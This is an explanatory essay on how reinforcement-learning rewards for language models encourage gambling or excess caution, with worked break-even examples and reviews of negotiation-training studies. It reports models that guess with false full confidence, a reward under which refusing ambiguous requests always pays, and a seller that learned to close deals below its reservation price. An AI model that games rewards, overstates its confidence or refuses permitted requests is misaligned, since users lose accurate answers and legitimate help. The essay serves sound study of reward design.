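With the Brier score itself as the reward, the figures were 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it. This comparison is less clean because the run with the division produced 121 unusable forecasts and the other run produced 3, and each unusable forecast counted as a 2. These forecasts account for roughly half of the difference. Among usable forecasts, dropping the division still significantly improved the score under both rewards. The accuracy of the model's top choice did not differ significantly in either comparison, so an accuracy check would have missed the fault here too.

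### Whether current methods still divide

Standard GRPO still includes the division. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) call GRPO the workhorse of training on answers that a program can check. Among its popular variants, Dr. GRPO drops the division, while DAPO keeps it and discards groups in which every run earned the same reward.

The division is less dangerous for a mathematics problem with one right answer, because chance does not decide which answers are right and the division multiplies all the scores in a group by the same positive number. But it changes how much each problem counts. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, calculated that a success on a problem the model solves with probability p receives a score of √((1 − p) / p). When p is 10%, a success scores 3 and a failure scores −1/3. Bay and Yearick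 estimated that, across a collection of 215,608 problems, the division raised the share of the training signal from very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%.

Giving rare successes extra weight helps if they are real but does harm if they are grading errors. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, stopped dividing by the group's standard deviation when training a search agent because the agent's rewards were noisy. With the division, a single run that beats the others in a group of 16 receives a score of 3.75, whether it earned 1.0 more than they did or only 0.1 more. When only the division was changed, the version without it led at every check, scoring 55.8 to 64.8 against 49.7 to 58.7.

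Other recent work also leaves out the division when rewards vary by degree. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) omits it by default, but accepts that dividing is often reasonable for pass-or-fail rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) found that removing the division led to an average improvement of 0.06 in the measure of how faithfully a model expresses its uncertainty.

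The evidence is mixed. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found that the choice of normalization made little difference in a short experiment with a small model on school mathematics. *GDPO* (2026) reports a failure after removing the division. The researchers trained a small model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. With standard GRPO, the model produced the right format 76% of the time. Without the division, it did so 0% of the time, although its accuracy was almost the same.

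A developer training a model to forecast uncertain events should therefore leave out the division, then check each part of the reward separately. To check the forecasts, the developer should compare them with how often the events happened, because accuracy at a 50% threshold can stay the same while the probabilities become useless.

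## How rewards for success encourage gambling

Suppose the developer replaces the client's payoff with a simpler reward, which is 1 if the client ends up with more than the offer of 6 and 0 otherwise. Accepting always earns 0 under this rule, while holding out earns 0.4 on average, so training moves the model toward holding out, even though it is the worse choice. More runs do not help, because the error is systematic. Even if the better offer came only once in a hundred times, holding out would still earn 0.01 on average, which is more than accepting earns.

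A small change to the rule has the opposite effect. If the client only has to end up with at least 6, accepting always earns the reward and holding out earns it 40% of the time, so the model learns to accept. That is the right choice here, but the model would also learn to accept if success brought 20 instead of 12, even though holding out would then be the better choice, worth 8 on average.

### The break-even chance of success

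To predict which way a reward will push, we can calculate how likely success has to be before the risky option earns more on average. Write *s* for the reward for the safe option, *a* for the reward when the risk succeeds, and *b* for the reward when it fails. The break-even chance is

p* = (s − b) / (a − b)

The client's own payoffs give a break-even chance of (6 − 0) / (12 − 0), or 50%. A reward encourages gambling if its break-even chance is lower than the client's, and excessive caution if it is higher. The advice is wrong when the true chance of success, here 40%, lies between the two break-even chances.

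| Client's payoffs from holding out | Reward | Client's break-even | Reward's break-even | Advice the reward favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or 0 | The result | 50% | 50% | Accept (right) |
| 12 or 0 | 1 for more than 6 | 50% | 0% | Hold out (wrong) |
| 12 or 0 | 1 for at least 6 | 50% | 100% | Accept (right) |
| 20 or 0 | 1 for at least 6 | 30% | 100% | Accept (wrong) |
| 20 or −10 | The result, but never below 0 | 53% | 30% | Hold out (wrong) |
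| 20 or 0 | The result, minus 6 after a failure | 30% | 46% | Accept (wrong) |

The fifth row shows the effect of a reward that can't go below zero. A failure costs the client 10, so holding out is worth 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10 = 2 to the client on average. Under this reward, holding out earns 8 on average, which beats the offer. An adviser who receives a share of the gains but pays nothing toward the losses has the same incentive to hold out.

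Outcome bias in a grader doesn't always lead to gambling. The biased grader in the first section gave 7 points for holding out when it succeeded and 3 when it failed, which averages 4.6 given the odds of success. Training on those grades would favour holding out only if the grader gave fewer than 4.6 points for accepting, perhaps because an ordinary deal looks unambitious.

### Copying and promoting the winners

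Instead of using rewards, developers often collect many runs, keep the successful ones and train the model to imitate them. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this as a standard way to train agents built on language models. For *Marathoner* (2026), the model Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 tasks with each of three agent programs, and the researchers kept the 40,820 runs that passed every test. Luck usually matters little in such tasks, because the same software tends to get the same test results every time.

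In the running example, suppose 100 runs are split equally between the two recommendations. Of the 50 that hold out, 20 end with 12 and 30 with nothing. The other 50 all end with 6. If the developer keeps only the runs that ended above 6, only the 20 lucky runs that held out remain. A model that imitates them will always hold out, and its average result will fall from 5.4 to 4.8.

Keeping only the runs that ended with at least 6 leaves fifty that accepted and twenty that held out, so the share that held out falls from 50% to 29%. That is an improvement here, but the filter's effect depends only on how often each choice succeeds, not on how much a success is worth, so it would keep the same runs if success brought 20.

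A firm that promotes its most successful advisers applies a similar filter. Suppose fifty cautious advisers always recommend accepting and fifty gamblers always recommend holding out. After ten cases each, every cautious adviser has brought in 60. Each gambler has about a 17% chance of having brought in more, so at least one of the fifty almost certainly has. Even after a hundred cases each, the chance that a gambler leads the ranking is about 57%, if the cases are independent. Among equally skilled advisers, the one with the best record is just lucky, but a gambler who leads this ranking also follows a worse policy than half of the firm.

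### Counting only the best of several tries

Some training methods score a group of runs by its best member. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RSPO*, call such measures risk-seeking and illustrate them with two models. One always earns 6, while the other earns 5 on average. The second model still scores higher when only the better of two tries counts, because its expected score is then 7.5.

The adviser's problem works the same way. When only the best of *k* attempts counts, holding out is worth 12 × (1 − 0.6ᵏ) on average, which is 4.8 for one attempt, 7.7 for two and 10.4 for four. Accepting is worth 6 regardless of the number of attempts, so holding out is the better choice with two or more.

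Whether this is a mistake depends on how the client will use the model. A programmer can generate sixteen versions of a program, test them all and use the fastest, so the other fifteen don't matter. A client selling a company can do it only once and has to accept the result.

Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to every number of tries at once. Their objective, for rewards between 0 and 1, is

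J = ∫₀¹ log p(τ) dτ

where p(τ) is the probability that a run earns more than the threshold τ. The logarithm gives extra weight to thresholds that the model rarely exceeds. Ramasubramanian and colleagues proved that the resulting update is a weighted sum of the updates for the best of one try, two tries, three tries and so on, with weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

They assume that a run's reward is fixed once the model has produced the run, so all the randomness comes from the model. The adviser's case breaks that assumption. Divide the payoffs by 12 to fit the scale, and let *h* be the probability that the model recommends holding out. The client gets more than nothing with probability 1 − 0.6h and more than 6 with probability 0.4h. Half of the thresholds lie below the offer and half above it, so the objective becomes

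J = ½ log(1 − 0.6h) + ½ log(0.4h)

This is highest when h = 5/6. The objective would train the adviser to hold out in five out of six cases, whereas the average payoff would train it never to hold out.

### Disasters too rare to appear in the results

A policy can succeed almost every time and still be bad. Suppose that on each trial a policy has a 99.9% chance of gaining 1 point and a 0.1% chance of losing 5,000. Its expected value is 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 5,000, or about −4 points per trial. Yet a grader who watches 500 trials has a 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, chance of seeing only successes. The grader would need about 3,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one loss.

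The 500 trials without a disaster don't show that the policy is worth using. It is worth using only if disasters happen less than once in about 5,000 cases. At the usual 95% confidence level, 500 clean trials rule out only rates above 0.6%, which is thirty times that limit. Showing that the rate is low enough would take about 15,000 trials without a disaster.

In principle, the average update is still correct, as it is for other kinds of luck. But it averages many small updates in favour of the policy with a very rare, very large one against it. If training ends before the first disaster, it will only have reinforced the policy. A developer may also limit extreme rewards to keep training stable. With a lower limit of −10, the policy's average reward becomes 0.999 − 0.01, or about +0.99, so even unlimited training would reinforce the policy.

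Researchers who work on extreme losses face the same shortage of data. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026), on financial hedging, notes that only a small fraction of training observations fall in the extreme tail. It proposes fitting a statistical model to the tail and training on that. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, describe direct sampling as a highly inefficient way to estimate rare, severe failures of language models. Their method repeatedly shifts effort toward partly written responses that seem likely to end in failure, while keeping the estimated probability of failure valid. Both approaches need a way to recognise a disaster, which is harder for a treaty than for a trading loss.

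### What researchers have seen in AI models

The calculations above show what a reward favours, but not what a model will learn from it. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) provides the clearest experimental evidence on what models learn. It studies models that learn which actions preceded which results in recorded runs. A developer specifies a high result, and the model outputs the action that usually came before it.

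In the simplest task, one action always gives a reward of 1 and the other two are gambles. One gamble also often gives 1, but its average reward is −2.5. If the records contain all three actions equally often, a third of the runs that ended with 1 came from that gamble. A model asked for a result of 1 will therefore choose that gamble a third of the time and get an average reward of −0.17, however much data it has.

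The trained models did about as badly as this predicts. Their best average was −0.02, while always choosing the safe action averages 1.0. When Paster and colleagues labelled each run with the average result of similar runs instead of its own result, the models scored 1.0. The same change raised performance from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048. Earlier tests had mostly failed to reveal the problem because their tasks involved almost no chance.

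These were not language models, and none of them gave advice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states more generally that asking for a high result selects actions that sometimes turn out very well, rather than actions with the highest average result.

Tests of language models can encourage a simpler gamble, guessing the answer to a question. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, guessing can't lower the score. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists several well-known tests that score answers this way, including GPQA for science questions and SWE-bench for software repairs, and concludes that the best strategy is never to abstain.

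In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on questions that often lacked some of the necessary evidence. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model's accuracy rose from 40% to 63%. Its calibration error was 0.37, equal to its error rate, which implies that it stated almost complete confidence in nearly every answer. On six other sets of questions, its calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46 while its accuracy hardly changed.

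They then subtracted a penalty from the reward, equal to the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, scored as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under the original reward, a guess with a 40% chance of being right earns 0.4 on average, whatever confidence the model states. With the penalty, it earns 0.16 on average if the model states 40% and −0.2 if it states 100%. The model can still guess, but it gets a higher reward for stating how likely the guess is to be right. Training with the penalty reduced the calibration error to 0.03 on the original task and 0.21 on the others, with almost the same accuracy.

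Rewarding the best of several tries also changes what models learn. In *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, Walder and Karkhanis (2025) trained two models on mathematics problems to maximize either the average score of single tries or the best score in eight tries.

| Model | Training objective | Solved in one try | Solved in at least one of 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Single tries | 22.2% | 42.6% |
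| Gemma 2 9B | Best of eight | 20.7% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Single tries | 51.2% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Best of eight | 48.6% | 61.9% |

Training for the best of eight tries made both models somewhat worse when they had one try and better when they had sixteen. Walder and Karkhanis could often avoid this trade-off by changing the number of tries during training. For tasks that allow many tries, the riskier objective can be clearly better. When Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained models to speed up computer programs, the models trained with two standard methods just copied the original program. The new objective produced programs that ran 7.7 times faster when the researchers picked the best of 1,024 attempts.

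A target can encourage gambling even without training. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, choose in each round between leaving with their money and taking one of three gambles that all lost money on average. Prompts that told a model to set its own profit target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. They also raised the share of choices that went to the riskiest gamble from 26–32% to 38–42%, although its expected loss was the same as that of the least risky one. Telling models simply to maximise their final balance did not increase bankruptcies in this task.

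A profit target resembles a reward for beating the offer, because a model that leaves early is certain to miss the target. That can't fully explain the gambling, since models given targets raised them during almost half of their games. The models are also older than those now in use. In a separate slot-machine task, letting models choose their own stakes led to more bankruptcies, and explicitly telling them to maximise expected value reduced that increase.

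None of these experiments trained a language model on strategic choices with known odds. The next section covers negotiators trained on the deals they reach.

### Leaders who gamble to stay in office

Voters often can't tell whether a war was a sensible decision, because the leader who started it knew more than they did. They can only keep or remove the leader based on how the war ends. Downs and Rocke (1994) analysed this arrangement mathematically in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*. The threat of removal deters leaders from starting reckless wars, but voters will sometimes remove a leader who made the best possible decision in a difficult case. The threat can also prolong wars. A losing leader may fight on when well-informed voters would stop, because stopping means certain removal.

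Suppose that by making peace now, the country would lose 10 and the leader would lose office. Fighting on has a 20% chance of a victory worth 10 and an 80% chance of a defeat that loses 30. For the country, fighting on is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 30 = −22, compared with −10 for peace. But for a leader who cares only about staying in office, fighting on is better because it offers a 20% chance of doing so instead of none. The larger loss from defeat doesn't matter to a leader who would lose office anyway, just as a larger loss doesn't matter to an adviser whose own losses are capped.

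Goemans and Fey (2008) showed in *Risky but Rational* that leaders can have this incentive even when voters know everything. In their model, the larger the share *x* of the disputed prize the leader wins, the more likely each supporter is to back the leader. With *n* supporters, the leader's chance of keeping a majority is about Φ[√n (x − ½)], where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets. The curve is S-shaped, so a small change in *x* affects this chance most near *x* = ½, where the leader just keeps or just loses office.

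With 200 supporters, a leader heading for a 40% share has about an 8% chance of survival. A gamble with equal chances of a 30% or 50% share keeps the average share at 40% but raises the chance of survival to 25%. A leader heading for a 60% share has a 92% chance of survival, which an equal gamble between 50% and 70% would lower to 75%. Gambling therefore improves a leader's chance of survival when behind but not when ahead.

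Goemans and Fey apply the model to Germany's decision in January 1917 to begin unrestricted submarine warfare. German leaders expected to lose a long war and knew that the decision would probably bring the United States into the war. They also feared that a peace without gains would lead to revolution at home. This single case fits the model, but leaders who thought only of the national interest might also have gambled when defeat looked likely.

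*Leader Incentives and the Termination of Civil War* (Prorok, 2013) provides a broader test, using data on state and rebel leaders in a random sample of civil wars between 1980 and 2010. Leaders whom others held responsible for the war were more likely to be punished if it went badly. These leaders were also less likely to make concessions, and their wars were less likely to end and more likely to finish in either total defeat or major victory. This is what we would expect if leaders gamble for survival, although leaders who are responsible for a war may also believe in it more strongly.

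Fund managers may respond to rankings in a similar way, though the evidence is disputed. Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, studied 334 growth-oriented mutual funds between 1976 and 1991. Funds that were behind at mid-year increased their risk more in the following months than funds that were ahead. Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, did not find this pattern in daily returns and attributed the earlier result to errors in estimating risk from monthly returns.

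Voters can also encourage officials to gamble by failing to reward prevention. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) found that US voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about 15 dollars of future damage. An official who skips prevention saves a little money every year, and usually no disaster follows.

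*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) explains that, in many experiments, people who learn from their own experience tend to choose as if rare events were less likely than they are. People who instead read a description of the odds before a single choice tend to give rare events too much weight. A grader who has seen only successes may therefore underrate the risk of failure. A written estimate of that risk may correct this, but it can also lead the grader to overrate the risk.

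### When fear of failure produces caution

Severe punishment for failure can make the same person timid or reckless, depending on what happens if they do nothing. In *Rulers and Generals*, Kedziora and Stone (2009) model a general who has private information about whether to attack. The ruler sees what the general does and how any battle ends, then decides whether to replace the general. A general who stays on the defensive reveals nothing new, so the ruler's opinion doesn't change.

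If the ruler already thinks more highly of the general than of the replacement, the general can keep the job by defending, and fear of punishment prevents an attack even when the information favours one. If the ruler prefers the replacement, defending means certain dismissal, so the general attacks even when the information favours defending. When punishment is mild, a general who also cares about winning follows the information.

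The general's reputation therefore has the same effect as the bar in the adviser's reward. Punishing failure leads to caution when the safe option is good enough to pass, but it gives no reason to avoid a gamble when the safe option would fail too.

Kedziora and Stone illustrate the model with the Second World War but do not test it statistically. Churchill repeatedly pressed his generals in North Africa to attack, and dismissed Archibald Wavell after a failed offensive. But British generals did not face severe punishment after dismissal, and Wavell had been willing to resist orders that seemed unwise. Hitler's generals faced much worse, and he used threats to force reluctant commanders to act. Kedziora and Stone acknowledge that Erwin Rommel does not fit the pattern, because he took extraordinary risks even though Hitler thought highly of him.

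The football boards described earlier reacted to bad luck but did not detectably react to good luck. Under such a board, a manager whose job is secure has little to gain and something to lose by taking a risk, so we would expect caution. However, the study of dismissals did not measure managers' tactics.

Rewards for AI models can have the same asymmetry. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward for handling possibly dangerous requests. On a dangerous request, refusing earns 3 points and answering loses 3. On a harmless one, refusing loses 1.5 and answering earns 1.5. A model that can't tell which kind it has received therefore earns more on average by refusing whenever the chance of danger exceeds one third. On requests labelled ambiguous, refusing always earns more than answering, 2 points compared with 0.5.

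Models can also learn caution from descriptions instead of results. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained each of four models to match the choices of a copy of itself that had received a written description of a moderately risk-averse character. Such a character prefers a guaranteed $40 to a 50% chance of $100, but prefers a 75% chance of $600 to a guaranteed $5. The training worked to varying degrees. One model, Gemma-4-31B, answered without calculating and was too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of caution.

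Developers can set how cautious a model is more directly by adjusting the reward for abstaining. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, especially in larger models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that test instructions state how confident a model should be before it answers.

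The break-even formula gives the penalty that matches such a target. If a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *c*, answering raises the expected score only when confidence exceeds c / (1 + c). With no penalty, any guess is worth making. A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 3 sets it at 75%. The right penalty depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the person who relies on it, so a penalty that suits medical advice would make a model say "I don't know" too often in a pub quiz.

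## Rewarding negotiators by the deals they reach

Unlike most strategic decisions, a price negotiation ends in a number that a program can score, and a developer can simulate thousands of negotiations. Several research groups have therefore trained language models by rewarding them for the deals they reach. However, the price depends partly on luck, and the reward also has to cover negotiations that end without a deal.

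### Luck in a negotiated price

A *reservation price* is the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept. Suppose the adviser's client still has the offer of 6 and starts talks with a second bidder. Selling for less than 6 would be a mistake, so the client's reservation price is 6. The client neither knows nor controls the bidder's reservation price. If it is above 6, the difference is the total gain the two sides can divide. If it is below 6, no price benefits both, so they should not make a deal.

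| | Bidder's reservation price | Total gain | Price agreed | Client's gain | Client's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich bidder | 12 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 50% |
| Poor bidder | 8 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 50% |

The client's negotiator won half of the total gain in both bargains, but a reward equal to the client's gain would be three times as large with the rich bidder. Dividing the client's gain by the total gain makes the two rewards equal.

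Dividing by the available gain does not remove all the luck. Conceding an extra 0.5 lowers the negotiator's share by 8 percentage points with the rich bidder and 25 with the poor one, so the same slip looks three times as bad when there is little to divide. Two negotiators with the same average share can also bring in different amounts. One who wins 75% from the rich bidder and 25% from the poor one brings the client 5 in total, while one who does the reverse brings in 3. If the bidder would pay only 5, there is no gain, so the share cannot be calculated.

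The result also depends on who the counterpart is. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, had five models bargain with one another over the same products. As a buyer, OpenAI's o3 won 61.8% of the total gain when bargaining with DeepSeek-V3 but only 32.3% with a copy of itself. The counterpart also affected how often a model made a deal it should have refused. When no price could benefit both sides, GPT-4.1 as seller still sold to o3 in 11.5% of cases, but apparently never to the other four buyers, since its average across all five was 2.3%.

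Choosing a counterpart can also be a skill. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a seller that negotiates with several buyers whose budgets are hidden, with too few messages to bargain fully with all of them. Untrained models tended to settle on whoever bid high early. The trained seller learned to probe for buyers with larger budgets, so correcting its reward for the buyer's budget would have removed credit for some of its skill as well as for luck.

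In GRPO, dividing a negotiator's gain by the total gain often has little effect. All the runs in a group face the same reservation prices, so comparing them already removes the luck of meeting a rich bidder. Standard GRPO also divides by the spread of the group's rewards, which cancels any change of scale. Dividing by the total gain still matters if the reward includes fixed amounts, such as a penalty for breaking a rule, because it changes the size of the negotiator's gain relative to those amounts.

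### A reward that ignored bad deals

In the game that Bergemann and colleagues designed, a buyer and a seller negotiate over one of 2,332 products from Craigslist and Amazon. Each knows only its own reservation price. The seller posts a price, and the two then take turns for up to ten rounds. Formal offers are separate from messages, so a program can identify what each side has committed to. Either side can accept an offer or quit. In about 35% of cases, no price benefits both sides.

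Bergemann and colleagues trained two sizes of the open model Qwen3, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters (8B and 14B). Each model first learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself. It then negotiated against GPT-4.1, sometimes as buyer and sometimes as seller, and GRPO compared eight runs of each case. The reward was

R = 0.5 × parsing + 0.5 × execution + 0.5 × consistency + share

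- *Parsing* is the fraction of the model's messages that contain a readable command.
- *Execution* is the fraction of those commands that work.
- *Consistency* falls if the model accepts a worse offer than one it rejected earlier, or proposes terms worse than those its opponent has already rejected.
- *Share* is the model's share of the total gain if it makes a good deal, and 0 if there is no deal.

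The share was also 0 after a bad deal, in which the model sold below its reservation price or bought above it. But in the game's formal definition, a bad deal is worth minus infinity.

Suppose the model is selling for the client, whose limit is 6, to a bidder who will pay at most 5. If its commands and offers are valid, it earns 1.5 whether it walks away or sells at 5. With the rich bidder, it earns 1.5 for walking away and about 1.67 for selling at 7. Closing a deal therefore never earns less than walking away and sometimes earns more. A model that doesn't reliably compare the price with its limit can still earn a high reward by tending to say yes in every negotiation.

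The table shows how the trained sellers did in 400 cases where a good deal was possible and 400 where none was. The average share is the product of the two columns before it and counts a failure to agree as zero. Bergemann and colleagues also use this measure to rank the larger models. The sellers had not been trained against o3-mini.

| Seller and opponent | Stage | Deals closed when a good deal was possible | Share in those deals | Average share | Bad deals when none was possible |
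|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, GPT-4.1 | Untrained | 80% | 33% | 26% | 4% |
| | After imitation | 70% | 61% | 43% | 0.5% |
| | After GRPO | 78% | 32% | 25% | 4% |
| 8B, o3-mini | Untrained | 70% | 25% | 17% | 4% |
| | After imitation | 57% | 65% | 37% | 0.25% |
| | After GRPO | 69% | 26% | 18% | 6.5% |
| 14B, GPT-4.1 | Untrained | 97% | 39% | 38% | 0% |
| | After imitation | 49% | 58% | 29% | 0.25% |
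| | After GRPO | 99% | 40% | 40% | 0.25% |

Imitation had nearly eliminated the 8B seller's bad deals, but reinforcement learning brought them back. Against GPT-4.1, bad deals rose from 2 in 400 to 16, the same number the untrained model made. Against o3-mini, they rose from 1 to 26, more than the untrained model made. The 14B seller made at most one bad deal in 400 at every stage against either opponent. As buyers, both sizes almost never made one.

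A bad deal and a sensible walk-away earn the same reward on average, so averaging over more runs would not separate them. The decision itself is easy to grade, because the seller's instructions state its reservation price and the seller can see the offer. By comparing the two, a grader can tell that selling at 5 is wrong without knowing the bidder's limit or what happened next. Bergemann and colleagues counted these mistakes automatically when they tested the models, but the training reward left them out.

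The missing penalty explains the fall in the 8B seller's share less well. Bergemann and colleagues argue that the models learned to hold out for good terms through imitation and then learned to close from the reward. That fits the 14B seller, which closed twice as many deals after GRPO and raised its average share from 29% to 40%. But the 8B seller's average share against GPT-4.1 fell from 43% to 25%, and average share fell in six of the eight combinations of size, role and opponent. The last part of the reward increases with average share, so these falls lowered the reward for deals, and a reward that favours closing can't be the whole reason for them.

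Something else in the training must have contributed. The rules on format and consistency supplied up to 1.5 of the 2.5 available points and may have pushed the models in another direction. Bergemann and colleagues also report that the models broke their reservation prices more than 30% of the time early in reinforcement learning, far more often than the imitation-trained models did in tests, but they do not explain the difference. They call the work a pilot study, with one training opponent and one training method.

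### A buyer that lost points for overpaying

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30B version of Qwen3 as a buyer, without an imitation stage. If it makes a deal, its reward is

R = (budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

with a lower limit of −1 and an upper limit of 1. The budget and the cost are the two reservation prices, so a good deal earns the buyer's share of the total gain, as in the study by Bergemann and colleagues. Quitting or running out of turns earns 0. Offering more than the budget ends the negotiation with a reward of −1.

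The seller used in training was an untrained copy of the same model, and a program stopped it from selling below cost. If the seller's cost exceeds the buyer's budget, any deal must exceed the budget by at least the difference, so it always earns −1. Walking away earns 1 more than such a deal, so training can teach the buyer to prefer it.

The buyer learned to walk away when no good deal existed, and its average reward in those cases rose from −0.438 toward 0. Across the whole test, it went over budget in 0.10% of negotiations, down from 10.35%.

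It also learned to bargain. In one test, the buyer had a budget of $56 for a cologne that cost the seller $23.24. The untrained model opened at $50 and soon paid $56, for a reward of 0. The trained model opened at $10 and paid $30, for a reward of 26 / 32.76, or 0.79. About twelve rounds of updates into training, the buyer was opening so low that sellers kept refusing, and its reward stalled. It then raised its opening offers, and lowered them again once it got better at persuasion. It needed no penalty for failing to agree, because it already missed out on the possible gain whenever there was no deal.

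On 128 products unseen in training, the trained buyer averaged a reward of 0.766, compared with 0.402 for GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort and 0.342 for Kimi-K2-Thinking, which has about a trillion parameters. Those models had no training on this game, and the trained buyer was facing the kind of seller it had practised on. In a fairer test, with GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained buyer's reward fell to 0.408, but GPT-5.4 as buyer earned only 0.182. GPT-5.4 closed 91.4% of its deals and the trained buyer 75%, so a grader who counted deals would have ranked GPT-5.4 higher despite its lower reward.

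The trained buyer's scores also depended heavily on the counterpart. When Liu and colleagues instructed the original seller to be stubborn, the same buyer earned 0.117.

### Sellers that always had to close

Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained four sizes of Google's open model Gemma 4 as sellers. The contracts have seven to ten terms, such as price and delivery, which the two sides value differently. The reward for a deal is the contract's value to the seller, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible contract to 1 for the best. Failing to agree earns −0.3. Unreadable messages and long negotiations reduce the reward slightly.

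Even the worst contract is worth more to the seller than −0.3, so the seller never has a reason to walk away. The study can therefore measure how well models bargain, but not whether they refuse bad deals.

Tabacof and Joglekar trained sellers against two buyers, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, and tested each seller in 1,152 negotiations with two other buyers, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. They also varied the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves a model's weights.

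| Size | Untrained | Trained, original rate | Trained, triple rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3B | 0.422 | 0.424 | 0.460 |
| 4.5B | 0.429 | 0.453 | 0.518 |
| 12B | 0.525 | 0.588 | 0.601 |
| 31B | 0.542 | 0.620 | 0.623 |

The smallest model seemed unable to learn at the original rate. Tripling the rate clearly improved its score, but it still scored below the untrained 12B model. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each version only once, and the two smaller models have a different design from the larger ones, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of size.

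At ten times the original rate, the 2.3B seller reached 0.473, the highest score for its size. Its score rose by 0.112 against GPT-5.6-Terra, a relative of the training buyers, but did not detectably change against Claude Sonnet 5. In negotiations that failed, it kept making counter-offers without conceding anything. Meeting an easy buyer in a single negotiation is luck, but a model that meets the same kind of buyer throughout training can learn a strategy that works only against that kind. The study used one test buyer from each family, so it can't show whether the family or the individual model made the difference.

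### Why the results differ

| | Bergemann and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Tabacof and Joglekar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained models | Buyers and sellers, 8B and 14B | Buyer, 30B | Sellers, 2.3B to 31B |
| Good deal | Share of total gain | Share of total gain | Value of contract to seller |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Bad deal | 0 | Negative, down to −1 | Not possible under the reward |
| Training opponent | GPT-4.1 | Untrained copy, held to its cost | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini |
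| Bargaining after reinforcement learning | About the same as untrained | Much better | Better in nearly every version |

The penalty for bad deals is the most likely reason that the 30B buyer learned to refuse them, while the 8B seller, trained without a penalty, stopped refusing them. Not every model needed one, since the 14B seller kept to its limit without it. A reward that ignores bad deals does the most harm to a model that doesn't already avoid them reliably.

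Walk-aways can't explain the difference in bargaining skill, because Bergemann and colleagues scored good deals and walk-aways the same way Liu and colleagues did. The opponent may explain part of it, since the 30B buyer trained against an untrained copy of its own model, which was probably easier to exploit than GPT-4.1. But the 30B buyer also did well against GPT-5.4, which it had not faced in training. Its learning rate was ten times that of the 8B model in the other study. Learning rates are hard to compare across models and training systems, but the Gemma results show that a rate set too low can make training look useless. The studies also differ in model size and in how much of the reward depends on format. No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time.

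### Choices in designing the reward

Rewarding the model for the client's gain in money gives the most weight to the largest deals, which are presumably the ones the client cares about most. Rewarding it for the client's share of the total gain stops large deals from dominating training and makes scores easier to compare between cases, but requires knowing both sides' reservation prices. These are easy to know in a simulation but can rarely be learned after a real negotiation. The scale Tabacof and Joglekar used requires only the client's own valuation of the possible contracts.

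Walking away should earn 0 if the reservation price already reflects what the client can get elsewhere. Penalizing a failure to agree has the same effect as lowering that price. If the reward is the share of the total gain and the penalty is 0.3, a seller facing the rich bidder earns a higher reward by accepting any price above 6 − 0.3 × 6, or 4.2, than by walking away, although the client has an offer of 6. If failed talks use up the client's time or money, it is clearer to include that loss in the reservation price.

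A bad deal should earn less than walking away, as Bergemann and colleagues recommend for future work. A fixed penalty suits a limit that the negotiator has no authority to exceed. If the limit is only the client's break-even point, a penalty proportional to the loss is better, because a negotiator who overpays by 1 has done less harm than one who overpays by 40. The formula that Liu and colleagues used gives both overpayments −1 when no good deal is possible. Bergemann and colleagues also suggest teaching a model to stay within its limits before rewarding it for larger gains, but they did not test this.

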